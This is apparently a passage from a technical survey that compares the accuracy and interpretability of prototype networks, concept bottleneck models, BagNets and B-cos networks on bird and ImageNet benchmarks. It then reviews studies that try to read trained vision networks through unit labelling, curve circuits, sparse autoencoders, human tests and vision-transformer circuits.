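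The table below shows accuracy on CUB, in percent, from the comparison by Janusz and colleagues. PIP-Net, InfoDisent and LucidPPN are later prototype networks, and ConvNeXt-Tiny is a newer CNN than ResNet-50.

| Classifier | On ResNet-50 | On ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 84.5 | 88.4 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5 | – |
| InfoDisent | 83.0 | 84.1 |
| PIP-Net | 82.0 | 84.3 |
| LucidPPN | – | 81.5 |

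ProtoPool is as accurate as its ResNet-50 backbone, but ResNet-50 is no longer a strong network, and an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny beats ProtoPool by about three percentage points. The prototype networks in the table that are built on ConvNeXt-Tiny are four to seven points less accurate than ConvNeXt-Tiny itself. The gap is wider when classifying 120 breeds of dog, where ConvNeXt-Tiny gets 92.0% and PIP-Net 80.8%.

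*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, August 2026) describes a design that may remove the loss of accuracy. It reserves a few output channels for each species before training starts. With three per species, CUB would need 600. At each cell of the grid the channels' values add up to 1, so one cell can't count fully towards two parts. The network keeps each channel's highest value, rescales the whole list to length 1, and chooses the species whose channels have the largest sum. OPAL trains in one stage, whereas ProtoPNet alternates between several. Carretero and colleagues report that OPAL beats the ordinary versions of the CNNs it is built on, across fine-grained collections of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers. Other teams have not yet confirmed this, and prototype networks have tended to do worse when other teams train them.

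Janusz and colleagues say that prototype networks typically struggle at the scale of ImageNet and that many require retraining the backbone, which takes a lot of compute. Their network, ProtoQuant, leaves the backbone unchanged and assigns its features to a fixed set of learned codes, about ten per class. They describe its ImageNet accuracy as competitive with other prototype methods, a lower standard than matching a black-box model.

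A classifier can be accurate even if its prototypes are hard to read. *Personalized Interpretability* also lists purity, a measure of how consistently each prototype picks out one part of the bird, where 1 is perfect. A prototype with low purity might match a head in one photograph and a wing in another, so a reader who gave it a name would often be wrong. ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, has an accuracy of 82.2% but a purity of only 0.13. ProtoPool is more accurate than ProtoPNet but has a lower purity, 0.35 compared with 0.44.

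Explanations can also be long. In the 2025 rerun, ProtoPNet used about 1,350 of its 2,000 prototypes for a typical CUB picture, while PIP-Net used 68.

The highlighted patch may not contain all of the evidence either, because in a deep CNN a grid cell's values can depend on most of the image, not just the area the cell covers. Janusz and colleagues report that slight changes to images reduced ProtoPNet's accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2% and InfoDisent's from 83.7% to 67.2%. ProtoQuant's accuracy on ConvNeXt-Tiny fell only from 87.9% to 86.2%. Its codes therefore respond more consistently, but that consistency doesn't show what each code means.

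### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model scores a picture on named concepts before classifying it. One part of the network computes the scores, c = g(x), where x is the picture and c might be 0.9 for "curved beak" and 0.1 for "red wing". A second, simpler part computes the label from those scores alone, y = f(c). A birdwatcher who sees that the beak is straight can change the curved-beak score to 0 and use f to recalculate the species.

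The original version, from 2020, needed people to label the concepts in the training pictures. Many newer versions use CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions that turns both into lists of numbers that can be compared. A language model writes a list of concepts for each class, and each concept's score is the similarity between its numbers and the picture's. The label usually comes from a weighted sum of these scores.

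Concept models used to be clearly less accurate than ordinary networks, but the best recent ones nearly match their backbones. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) compares its concept model with a linear probe, an ordinary linear classifier on the same CLIP features. The concept model scored 84.5% on ImageNet and 84.8% on CUB, against 83.9% and 84.5% for the probe. Across eleven datasets, the probe led slightly, 87.4% to 87.0%, and the concept model fell further behind on skin tumours and satellite photographs.

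To build the model, Gong and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A vision-language model then named each direction by describing the photographs that activated it most. The researchers kept a set of named concepts whose CLIP text features could together reproduce the image features. For each new image, the model approximates the image's features with a weighted sum of a few concepts, discards the remainder, and classifies the sum.

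This explains much of the accuracy, because a linear classifier can do almost as well on a sum that closely copies the features as on the features themselves. In a test without training labels, plain CLIP got 72.90% on ImageNet and the concept version got 72.89%, so the copy is evidently very good. But it would preserve useful information whether or not the names were right, so the accuracy is weak evidence that they are.

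The choice of backbone often affects accuracy more than the bottleneck does. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested concept bottleneck models on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 backbone, the best concept model reached 90.1% accuracy, and the probe, which has no bottleneck, reached 91.3%. With Perception Encoder, a newer network, the figures were 96.1% and 96.6%. Changing the backbone raised the best concept model's accuracy by six points, while removing the bottleneck would have raised it by 1.2 points at most.

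A newer backbone doesn't always give a better result. Tapli and colleagues' concept model scored 81.6% on the full ImageNet collection with the newer Perception Encoder, about three points less than Gong and colleagues' model with CLIP. It scored 86.7% on CUB, but with a ResNet-18 that the team had fine-tuned on those birds, so that figure isn't comparable with scores from unmodified CLIP features.

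### Small patches and exact linear maps

Other designs restrict the calculation itself instead of using prototypes or concept names. In a BagNet, each feature depends on one square of the picture, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network computes the evidence for each class from every square and adds it up, much as an additive model adds up the contributions of its columns, so a reader can trace a score back to the squares that produced it. But the sum ignores how the squares are arranged. A beak above a wing counts the same as a beak below a wing, unless one square contains both.

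B-cos networks can use the whole picture. An ordinary unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A B-cos unit reduces this sum when the inputs and the weights form different patterns. In the notation of *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025), it computes

output = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × ŵᵀx.

Here x is the input, ŵ is the list of weights scaled to length 1, and cos(x, w) measures how well the two line up, from −1 to 1. When B is 2, an input that lines up perfectly with the weights produces an output equal to the input's length. A cosine of 0.5 produces a quarter of that length, whereas an ordinary unit with the same weights would give half. Training therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that matter, which makes them easier to recognize when plotted.

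For a given picture x, every cosine is a known number, so each layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix of weights. Multiplying these matrices together gives a single matrix, W(x), and the network's output is exactly W(x) times x. A B-cos network's score is therefore the sum of the contributions from each pixel value, with no added constant. Many ordinary networks can be rewritten in a similar way, but their scores include a constant that the pixel contributions leave out.

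But the table W(x) changes from picture to picture. It shows how much each pixel counted in that picture, but not how the network arrived at those weights. The local formulas for loan applicants have the same weakness, but it is worse for photographs because the quantities in the formula are individual pixels, so a reader has to look at the pattern of contributions and judge whether it resembles a beak.

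*B-cos GNNs* (2026) describes B-cos networks as competitive in computer vision. This suggests that they lose little or no accuracy, but it doesn't show that they are as accurate as conventional networks, let alone the strongest ones at the time.

### Leakage

Of these designs, concept bottlenecks are meant to be the most interpretable, because they should base the label only on named concepts. Leakage undermines this when the concept scores carry information about the label beyond what their names mean. For example, the network might score "curved beak" at 0.71 for one species and 0.74 for another, though both have curved beaks. The final step can use the difference to distinguish them, although a reader would take both scores to mean the same thing.

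One way to detect leakage is to replace the concepts with irrelevant words. Wang and Paschke (2026) did this in *Concept Flow Models*, keeping the number of concepts the same. On CUB, a concept model was right 65.1% of the time with 400 suitable phrases and 52.2% with random dictionary phrases. Guessing among the 200 species would give 0.5%, and a linear probe on the same features got 71.7%. On a collection of small ImageNet pictures, the concept model scored 69.9% with suitable phrases and 68.8% with random ones, so choosing suitable phrases added only about one point.

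Tapli and colleagues explain how a classifier can be accurate even when its concepts have nothing to do with the images. Many CLIP-based models multiply the features by one table of weights to get concept scores, then multiply those scores by another table to get the label. These two multiplications are equivalent to one, just as multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6. With about as many concepts as features, the combined step can reproduce any linear classifier on the features, whatever the concepts are called. On the 100-class part of ImageNet, such a model was over 85% accurate with random strings of letters as its concepts, and also with terms from Roman law.

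Tapli and colleagues prevent this by adding a nonlinear layer before the concept scores and training the scores to match the similarities from a separate vision-language model. Accuracy then falls by roughly 25 points with irrelevant concepts, which shows that the choice of concepts now matters. Some leakage remains, since accuracy with meaningless strings is still around 60%, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes.

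Wang and Paschke use a tree of small bottlenecks, each with its own concepts. The first might separate animals from vehicles, and later ones cats from dogs. On ten simple image classes, replacing suitable concepts with random ones reduced the tree's accuracy from 91.6% to 76.5%, while an ordinary concept model still scored 89.2% with random ones. The tree helps less with birds. It scored 65.7% with suitable phrases and kept most of that accuracy, scoring 47.1%, with random phrases unrelated to birds.

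### An audit on birds

Results with random words show that leakage is possible, but not where the extra information comes from in a model with sensible concepts. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues investigated this in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026).

In the original collection of bird photographs, one paid annotator per photograph recorded which of 312 attributes the bird had. Most concept models use a processed version, which keeps only 112 concepts and applies the majority answer for a species to all of its photographs. A photograph may therefore be labeled "red legs" even though branches hide the legs. The processed labels agree with the annotators' answers for the same photograph only about 82% of the time. Because every photograph of a species has the same labels, a network can also get all of the concepts right by recognizing the species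 and outputting that species' labels, although it is meant to identify the concepts first and infer the species from them.

Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers on the annotators' answers, without any pictures. The best classifier identified the right species 37.5% of the time, while concept models regularly exceed 70%. This difference of more than 30 points needs an explanation, even though 37.5% is not a strict ceiling. The annotators made mistakes, and a picture contains finer evidence than a yes-or-no answer, such as exactly how curved a beak is.

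Part of it comes from routes around the scores. The audit covers an ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM) and a concept embedding model (CEM), which gives each concept a list of internal numbers, called an embedding, as well as a score. For each model, Saralajew and colleagues fitted simple classifiers that had access only to certain outputs, and calculated three differences in accuracy:

- The bypass gap is the model's own accuracy minus the accuracy available from its concept scores.
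- The encoding gap is the accuracy available from the exact scores minus the accuracy available after turning each score into yes or no.
- The embedding gap is the accuracy available from the embeddings minus the accuracy available from the scores.

The results, in percentages and percentage points, were as follows. Saralajew and colleagues calculated the gaps before rounding.

| Model and labels | Own accuracy | From exact scores | From yes-or-no scores | Bypass gap | Encoding gap | Embedding gap |
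|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, labels per species | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 7.2 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| CBM, labels per species | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 3.6 | 0.6 | – |
| CEM, labels per picture | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 15.3 | 13.4 | 16.3 |
| CBM, labels per picture | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | 1.0 | 5.1 | – |

With labels for each picture, the CEM loses 15 points when a classifier is given only the scores a user would see. The embeddings contain enough information to recover those points, so the scores omit part of what the model uses. The CBM's bypass gap is much smaller. Some of it may come from a difference in training, because the CBM learned its final step together with its concept scores, while the test classifier was trained afterwards.

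When all images of a species share one set of labels, a small encoding gap doesn't show that the scores measure the features they are named after. The CEM loses only 0.1 points when its scores are rounded to yes or no, but it could have worked out the species first and then set the scores to match, because the pattern of yes-or-no answers can itself identify the species.

To find out how such information gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues changed the backbone and kept the rest of the model similar. They used BagNets to limit how much of the picture each concept score could depend on, and trained on species-level labels:

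| Backbone | Concepts correct | Species correct, from concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, can use the whole picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With 33-pixel squares, accuracy falls to roughly the level that the annotators' answers can support. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet's concept scores comes from outside the local patch. Some of that information may be legitimate, since a wing pattern can be wider than 33 pixels. They also acknowledge that changing the backbone may change more than patch size, so the 29-point drop can't be attributed entirely to leakage.

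Training the model on concepts and species together made the concept scores more useful for predicting species but less accurate as measures of the concepts they were named after. In the model with 33-pixel squares, species accuracy rose from 43% to 55% while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%, a loss that can't be seen from species accuracy alone.

Small patches also show which part of the bird each score depends on. With species-level labels, the strongest patch was in the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The network often used the head to predict the colour of the wings or tail, because the head is a good clue to the species. It did this less when each picture had its own labels. The share in the right place rose to 46% for body concepts but fell to 59% for head concepts, and it remained below 10% for tails and legs. Restricting the network to small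 patches therefore doesn't ensure that it uses the patch a person would check.

In a final test, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept described. The CEM's score for that concept fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. A user watching the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change. Corrections are also affected. If "curved beak" has become a sign of a certain species, a user who looks at the beak and sets the score to 0 gives the final step different information from what they intended.

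The audit shows that accuracy on CUB, the figure researchers usually compare, can rise for reasons that make a concept model less interpretable. It covers only two older kinds of model on this one bird dataset, so it doesn't show that every concept model leaks this much.

### Distillation and adaptive concept sets

Concept models that prevent some of the leakage tend to lose accuracy. Tapli and colleagues tried to recover it with distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a more accurate model, called the teacher. Their teacher was a linear probe on the same ResNet-50 features. It gives a probability for every class, so for a picture of a wolf it might give husky 20%, which is more informative than the label "wolf" alone. They trained the concept model on both the labels and these probabilities.

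On the 100-class part of ImageNet, distillation raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, closing about a third of the gap to the teacher's 91.3%. On Places365, a collection of scene images, it raised accuracy from 33.6% to 35.4%, closing about an eighth of the gap to the teacher's 47.3%. Tapli and colleagues warn that they have not established whether the distilled models leak. Distillation rewards accurate class probabilities, which could lead the scores to carry more information about the label, so the accuracy gains might come partly from leakage.

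Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, instead build up a small set of concepts in rounds. AnyBottle starts with a frozen backbone, an opaque teacher trained on that backbone, and a large dictionary of unnamed directions from a sparse autoencoder. In each round, the software finds images on which the current concept model reproduces the teacher's output worst. It looks for patches that influence the teacher but not the concept model, lists the dictionary directions active there, and adds the one that best accounts for the remaining difference between the two models' outputs. In one round on a simple ten-class dataset, it added a direction for toothed chains, which improved recognition of chainsaws.

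After choosing the list of concepts, the software trains the final classifier on shortened versions of the list as well as the whole list, so the classifier can stop using further concepts once its confidence is high enough. It needed two concepts to identify one picture of a gorilla with 90% confidence, and 14 to identify a difficult picture of a polar bear with 95% confidence.

Across six image datasets, AnyBottle used an average of 145 concepts and was 0.4 points less accurate than its teacher. It was slightly more accurate than the teacher on flowers and within two points of it on dog breeds and skin lesions. On three of the simpler datasets, it needed 27 concepts or fewer to reach 90% of its full accuracy. People can check a few dozen concepts by hand, which they could not do with a dictionary of thousands.

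The tests were fairly small. The largest dataset had 102 classes, and the ImageNet tests used at most 20 classes at a time, so these results do not show that a short list would be enough for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For skin lesions, AnyBottle still needed about half of the active dictionary.

Stammer and colleagues also ran an ablation, removing parts of the method one at a time. When the software chose directions at random, it used 231 of them and scored only 2.1 points below the teacher. Careful selection makes the set smaller and more consistent, but a high score alone is poor evidence that the method has found the right concepts.

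After choosing the concepts, AnyBottle also names them, using an automated system that tests each one on edited pictures. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names. They acknowledge that if the teacher model relies on a shortcut, such as a ruler beside a skin lesion, the concept model will copy it. A short list of concepts makes the shortcut easier to notice, but only if someone recognizes what the concept represents.

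### Rudin's claim and the opaque backbone

In the 2021 survey, Rudin and colleagues wrote that many techniques for computer vision "do not sacrifice accuracy but gain substantial interpretability", even on the most challenging benchmarks. Their examples included ProtoPNet and the original concept bottleneck models. Later comparisons suggest the claim was too generous to ProtoPNet, but newer results support it better. ProtoPool is more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 at classifying birds, and the method from Gong and colleagues slightly beats a linear probe on ImageNet. AnyBottle comes close to its teacher's accuracy with far fewer concepts than earlier methods.

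These heads also let a user reject a prediction because the matching patches show different parts of the bird, or delete a prototype that responds to the background. In ProtoQuant, a user can switch off a code without retraining the network. Rudin and colleagues argue that visual explanations may be what people need from an image classifier. A birdwatcher, for example, may want to know which marks on a bird affected the classification without caring how the network detected an edge.

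The objection to ProtoPNet is that its backbone stays opaque. A reader can see that a wing in the new photograph matches a wing in an old one, and can check how the similarity scores add up to the classification. But the model computes each similarity by comparing two lists of learned numbers, so the reader can't tell whether the match depends on colour, shape, texture or something elsewhere in the picture. TabPFN-3 has the same problem, since a reader can see how much weight it gives each past borrower but not why.

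LucidPPN addresses part of this by processing colour separately from shape and texture, so a reader can see how much each contributed. Its accuracy on CUB is 81.5%, compared with 88.4% for an ordinary classifier on the same type of backbone. The method also relies on another network to find the parts of the bird.

Carretero and colleagues point out that a head on a frozen backbone can explain the backbone's features but not reshape them, so the quality of its prototypes depends on what the backbone has already learned. Its accuracy also depends on the backbone. When a concept model gains six points because someone replaced a ResNet-50 with Perception Encoder, the gain comes from the backbone, which is not interpretable.

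Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can understand, from partially interpretable ones. For tabular data they generally prefer fully interpretable models, and an EBM with a few dozen curves qualifies. The accurate image classifiers above are all only partially interpretable. When Rudin and colleagues claim that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy in vision, they are therefore using a weaker standard of interpretability than they apply to models that assess loans or defendants. This makes the vision result weaker evidence against the trade-off than the tabular result.

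Of the designs here, BagNets restrict the features themselves the most, and in the bird audit species accuracy fell from 72% to 43% with the largest squares. A reader still knows only which square produced a feature, because a network with many layers computes it. A better design might restrict the features while losing less accuracy, and nothing in the theory rules that out. For now, the interpretable image classifiers that match the accuracy of strong backbones do so by keeping those backbones, including the millions of weights that turn pixels into features.

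## Attempts to read trained vision networks

The most accurate image classifiers in the previous section all keep an opaque backbone. If people could learn to read a trained backbone without changing it, the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability would disappear for vision. They would have to follow the backbone's actual calculation, which a post hoc explanation does not have to do.

Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, divides this work into two steps and calls neither easy. The first is to understand all the neurons correctly, and the second is to understand the weights that connect them. Researchers usually treat each filter in a CNN layer as one neuron, or unit, whose activation is high wherever the filter's pattern occurs in a picture.

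### Matching units to concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated part of the first step. They assembled pictures in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% for the whole collection. They then compared the marked area with the area that people had labelled as, for example, "lamp":

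score = area in both / area in either.

A unit counted as a lamp detector if "lamp" was its best match and the score was above 0.04. This threshold is low, because if the marked area and the lamps are the same size, only about 8% of the marked area has to fall on lamps. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

They also checked the labels with human raters, using a version of AlexNet, an early CNN, that was trained to recognize places. The raters found a meaning for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. For those units, they accepted the automatic label 71% of the time and a human-written one 91% of the time. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because the list of concepts had too few words for simple patterns. A unit that detects something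 missing from the list scores badly even if its meaning is clear to a person.

The experiment most relevant to the trade-off applied a random rotation to the 256 units, replacing each with a weighted combination of all of them. The next layer can undo this rotation exactly, so the network's predictions stay the same. But the number of distinct concepts with their own detector fell by 80%. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate even though one has many more readable units.

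In the study's other comparisons, the more accurate networks sometimes had more detectors and sometimes fewer. Deeper networks, which were also more accurate, tended to have more. Batch normalization, a step that rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Tripling the width of the last convolutional layer (and removing some later layers) produced many more detectors but lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. These differences in accuracy are small, and the networks are now far behind the best.

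*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a follow-up partly funded by DARPA's explainable AI programme, again found units more interpretable than one would expect from arbitrarily chosen directions. But a label describes only what a unit responds to, and a reader also needs to know how the network computes that response.

### Tracing curves through InceptionV1

Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, took up the second step in *Thread* (2020), a series of articles. The opening article, *Zoom In* (2020), argued that the connections between neurons contain algorithms that people can understand. Much of the work concerned InceptionV1, a CNN also known as GoogLeNet.

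The group's most detailed example is a family of ten neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata and colleagues tested one of these neurons by generating images that activate it as strongly as possible, and always got curves. They also drew artificial curves with different angles, radii and colours, some of which raised its activation 24 standard deviations above the average. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the neuron's activations, and the patches that activated it strongly were the ones he had classed as curves.

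The neuron's weak responses are harder to interpret. It is active on about 11% of patches, usually slightly. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each patch by how strongly it activated the neuron, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. Some of the rest contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed, and some may have been misfires. Barely visible changes in a drawn curve could also alter the activation by several standard deviations. So "curve detector" describes the neuron's strong responses well but does not predict exactly what the neuron will do.

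*Curve Circuits* (2021) worked out from the weights how earlier neurons for lines and edges combine to detect curves. The researchers then set the weights of a small network by hand to follow the same method. Its curve neurons responded to drawn curves roughly as the learned ones did, over a range of angles and radii. This is strong evidence that the researchers understood the method, because a wrong account of it would probably have produced a network that behaved differently.

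But curves are an easy case. They are simple to draw, and their detectors are only a few layers from the input, so a person can trace every connection back to the pixels. These ten neurons are also only about 0.14% of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units. The group described circuits for more complex features too, and *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) mentions circuits in late layers that represent real-world objects, but Cammarata and colleagues acknowledged that not every neuron has a clear meaning.

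### Units with several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Network Dissection gives such a neuron a single label, which covers only part of what it does. It is also hard to trace a circuit through the neuron, because its connections may serve cats, cars or both. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls polysemantic neurons a roadblock for the original circuits work.

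Superposition is a common explanation for why one unit responds to unrelated things. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of unit activations. Suppose a layer with two units represents a cat face as (1, 0), a window as (0, 1) and the front of a car as (0.8, 0.6). The first unit then responds to both cat faces and cars, but the values of the two units together still distinguish them.

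A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. In the example, the activations (0.8, 0.6) could mean 0.8 of a cat face plus 0.6 of a window, or they could mean one car. The autoencoder prefers the description with fewer features, so it chooses the car. With a real network nobody knows the features in advance, and the autoencoder has to learn them from many pictures. It approximates the activations x at each position as

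x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where each d is a direction from a large dictionary and almost all the z values are zero. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the sum as close to x as possible. People then try to name the directions instead of the units. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied this method to the network's early layers and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable contribute to features the autoencoder can extract.

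Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, trained sparse autoencoders on six newer networks, and their checks show two weaknesses of the method. First, the sum of features only approximates the activations. It captured between 71% and 90% of their variance, depending on the network, and the part it misses may matter for some predictions. Second, the dictionary of features depends partly on chance. When they trained a second autoencoder on the same network with a different random seed, between 50% and 84% of the original features had a reasonably close match in the new dictionary. A feature without a match could still be real, but it is hard to call it one of the network's basic parts if it is missing after retraining with another seed.

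### Do people understand the units?

A researcher who labels a unit by looking at the images that activate it most may mislabel it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, 2023) therefore tested whether people could predict how a unit would respond. They used 767 units from nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet to much larger and newer ones, and recruited over 1,900 people on Mechanical Turk.

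Each participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. The participant then had to choose which of two new pictures activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. When the examples were real photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. They did worse when the examples were computer-generated images.

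The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues found no relation between accuracy and people's scores with photographs, and scores with generated images fell as accuracy rose. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old. Larger networks might be expected to be easier to interpret, since having more units reduces the need for superposition.

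The score of 80% also depended on an easy test, in which the two new pictures were among the most extreme in the collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme pictures for two of the networks, scores dropped sharply, and with generated examples they fell almost to chance. People had learned to recognize a unit's strongest responses but could say little about its ordinary behaviour, much as with the curve detector's weak responses.

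Colin and colleagues also found that a participant can sometimes choose correctly without understanding the unit. If the pictures that activate it least all show corn and one of the new pictures also shows corn, the other new picture is probably the answer. To measure this effect, the researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

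In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 27 above its own, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. This depends on how one corrects for the baseline. If each gain is divided by the distance from the baseline to a perfect score, the two networks tie at about 57%. Either way, the control weakens any ranking based on differences of a few points. However, it covers only two of the nine networks and gives no reason to think that the more accurate ones were easier to interpret.

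### Six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues then designed a study to avoid these problems. They compared six vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and pass information between the patches in every layer. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text. All the networks were about the same size except ViT-S, which was smaller.

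The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the final layer of each of the six networks. Using the same 559 photographs for every network, they selected the three features that mattered most to the network's classification of each photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per network. Participants learned about a feature from a generated image and nine photographs with heatmaps, which showed where the feature was active. Because there were no contrasting pictures, participants could not work out the answer by elimination.

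In the first test, people clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. The localizability score compares the click with a heatmap of that photograph, giving 50 for a spot with average activation and 100 for the most active spot. In the second test, people described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions by how well they matched the feature's top pictures according to CLIP (plausibility, where chance is 0.19) and by how similar different people's descriptions were (agreement). About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers the 377 who passed the quality checks, who gave about 13,400 responses in total.

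| Network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (labels) | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on every measure except confidence. People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest localizability and agreement, so a researcher who judged these features by how clear they seemed would have wrongly preferred it to ViT-B.

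The size of the gap depends on how the heatmaps are made. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks using heatmaps made with a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and DINOv3 and CLIP overtook ViT-S. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained well behind ViT-B. The evidence that some foundation models have less readable features is therefore stronger than the evidence that all of them do.

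### What six models can establish

Colin and colleagues also compared the scores with how well each network classified pictures, divided them into labelled regions and grouped the parts of an object. They found no significant correlation and concluded that a network's performance does little to predict whether people can interpret its features.

Six networks are too few to support that conclusion. With six data points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be significant in their test. The correlation between localizability and classification accuracy was −0.48, with a rough 95% interval from about −0.9 to +0.5. That range includes both a strong trade-off and a moderate tendency for better classifiers to be more readable. For dividing pictures into regions, the correlation with plausibility was −0.77, just short of significance. The correlations for grouping were close to zero.

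Networks of similar accuracy can differ in how readable their features are. DINOv2 and SigLIP match CLIP in classification accuracy but score about 8 points lower on localizability. DINOv3 is one of the most capable of the six networks and scores well above DINOv2. Its designers trained it to develop features that respond to limited areas of an image, and across the six networks, such features were easier to locate and describe. Colin and colleagues suggest training for these features deliberately, but acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether this would reduce accuracy.

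### Finding circuits in vision transformers

Both studies concern the meaning of individual units or features. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, instead looked for the routes that information takes through a vision transformer. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between patches, and an MLP block, which processes each patch separately. Each head and block adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. The researchers treat each head or block as a node in a graph, and each contribution from one node to a later one as an edge. A circuit is a set of edges sufficient for a particular task, such as recognizing zebras.

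To find the zebra circuit, they start with 128 photographs of zebras that the network classifies correctly. They also use a copy of each photograph in which software has removed the zebra and filled in the background. For one edge at a time, they replace the contribution from the original photograph with the contribution from the copy. If this hardly changes the network's score for "zebra" relative to other classes, they drop the edge from the circuit and go on to the next. During the search, every node therefore receives

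input = contributions from the original (edges in the circuit) + contributions from the copy (all other edges).

A circuit is faithful if the network performs almost as well in this state as it normally does. The researchers selected edges by the change in score but tested faithfulness by classification accuracy. On ViT-B, their circuits preserved almost all of the accuracy with fewer than 10% of the edges. A method that estimates the importance of edges from gradients needed about ten times as many. Circuits for similar classes shared more edges. For example, the circuit for one breed of corgi overlapped more with the circuit for another breed than with the one for revolvers.

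Żukowska and colleagues used the circuits to change what a network does, which is a better check on whether they matter. CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which writing a word such as "orange" on a picture leads the network to classify it as an orange. They found the circuits that carry the effect of the text and subtracted that effect from them. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. They had set the strength of the correction to remove about 90% of successful attacks, so the small loss of accuracy is the more informative result. With text around the border, accuracy fell further, from 57.1% to 49.9%. Applying the same correction to edges outside the circuit stopped the attacks only after it had badly damaged the network's accuracy.

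### How much behaviour a circuit accounts for

The 90% of edges outside the circuit still operate, but they carry information from the picture without the zebra. The circuit therefore explains only the difference the zebra makes, not everything the network does with the photograph. The main test uses only pictures of the target class, so it doesn't show whether the zebra circuit would reject a picture of a horse. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by combining the circuits for two classes, and report that the combination can tell the classes apart without further training.

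The circuits also varied when the researchers repeated the search for the same class with different photographs. The edges common to two circuits made up 60% to 80% of all the edges found in either one. If both circuits have 100 edges, 60% means that they share 75 and each has 25 of its own. The researchers think the network contains several overlapping routes to the same answer. If so, one circuit is a sufficient account of the behaviour but not the only one, and another route may take over if someone disables it.

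Two other studies cut connections from networks that recognize visual categories. Andrade (2025) found circuits with an average sparsity of 45.3%, so roughly half of the connections remained. These circuits kept 90.9% of the full network's score on a test of how well a circuit can substitute for it. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports much smaller circuits, which needed a median of 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score.

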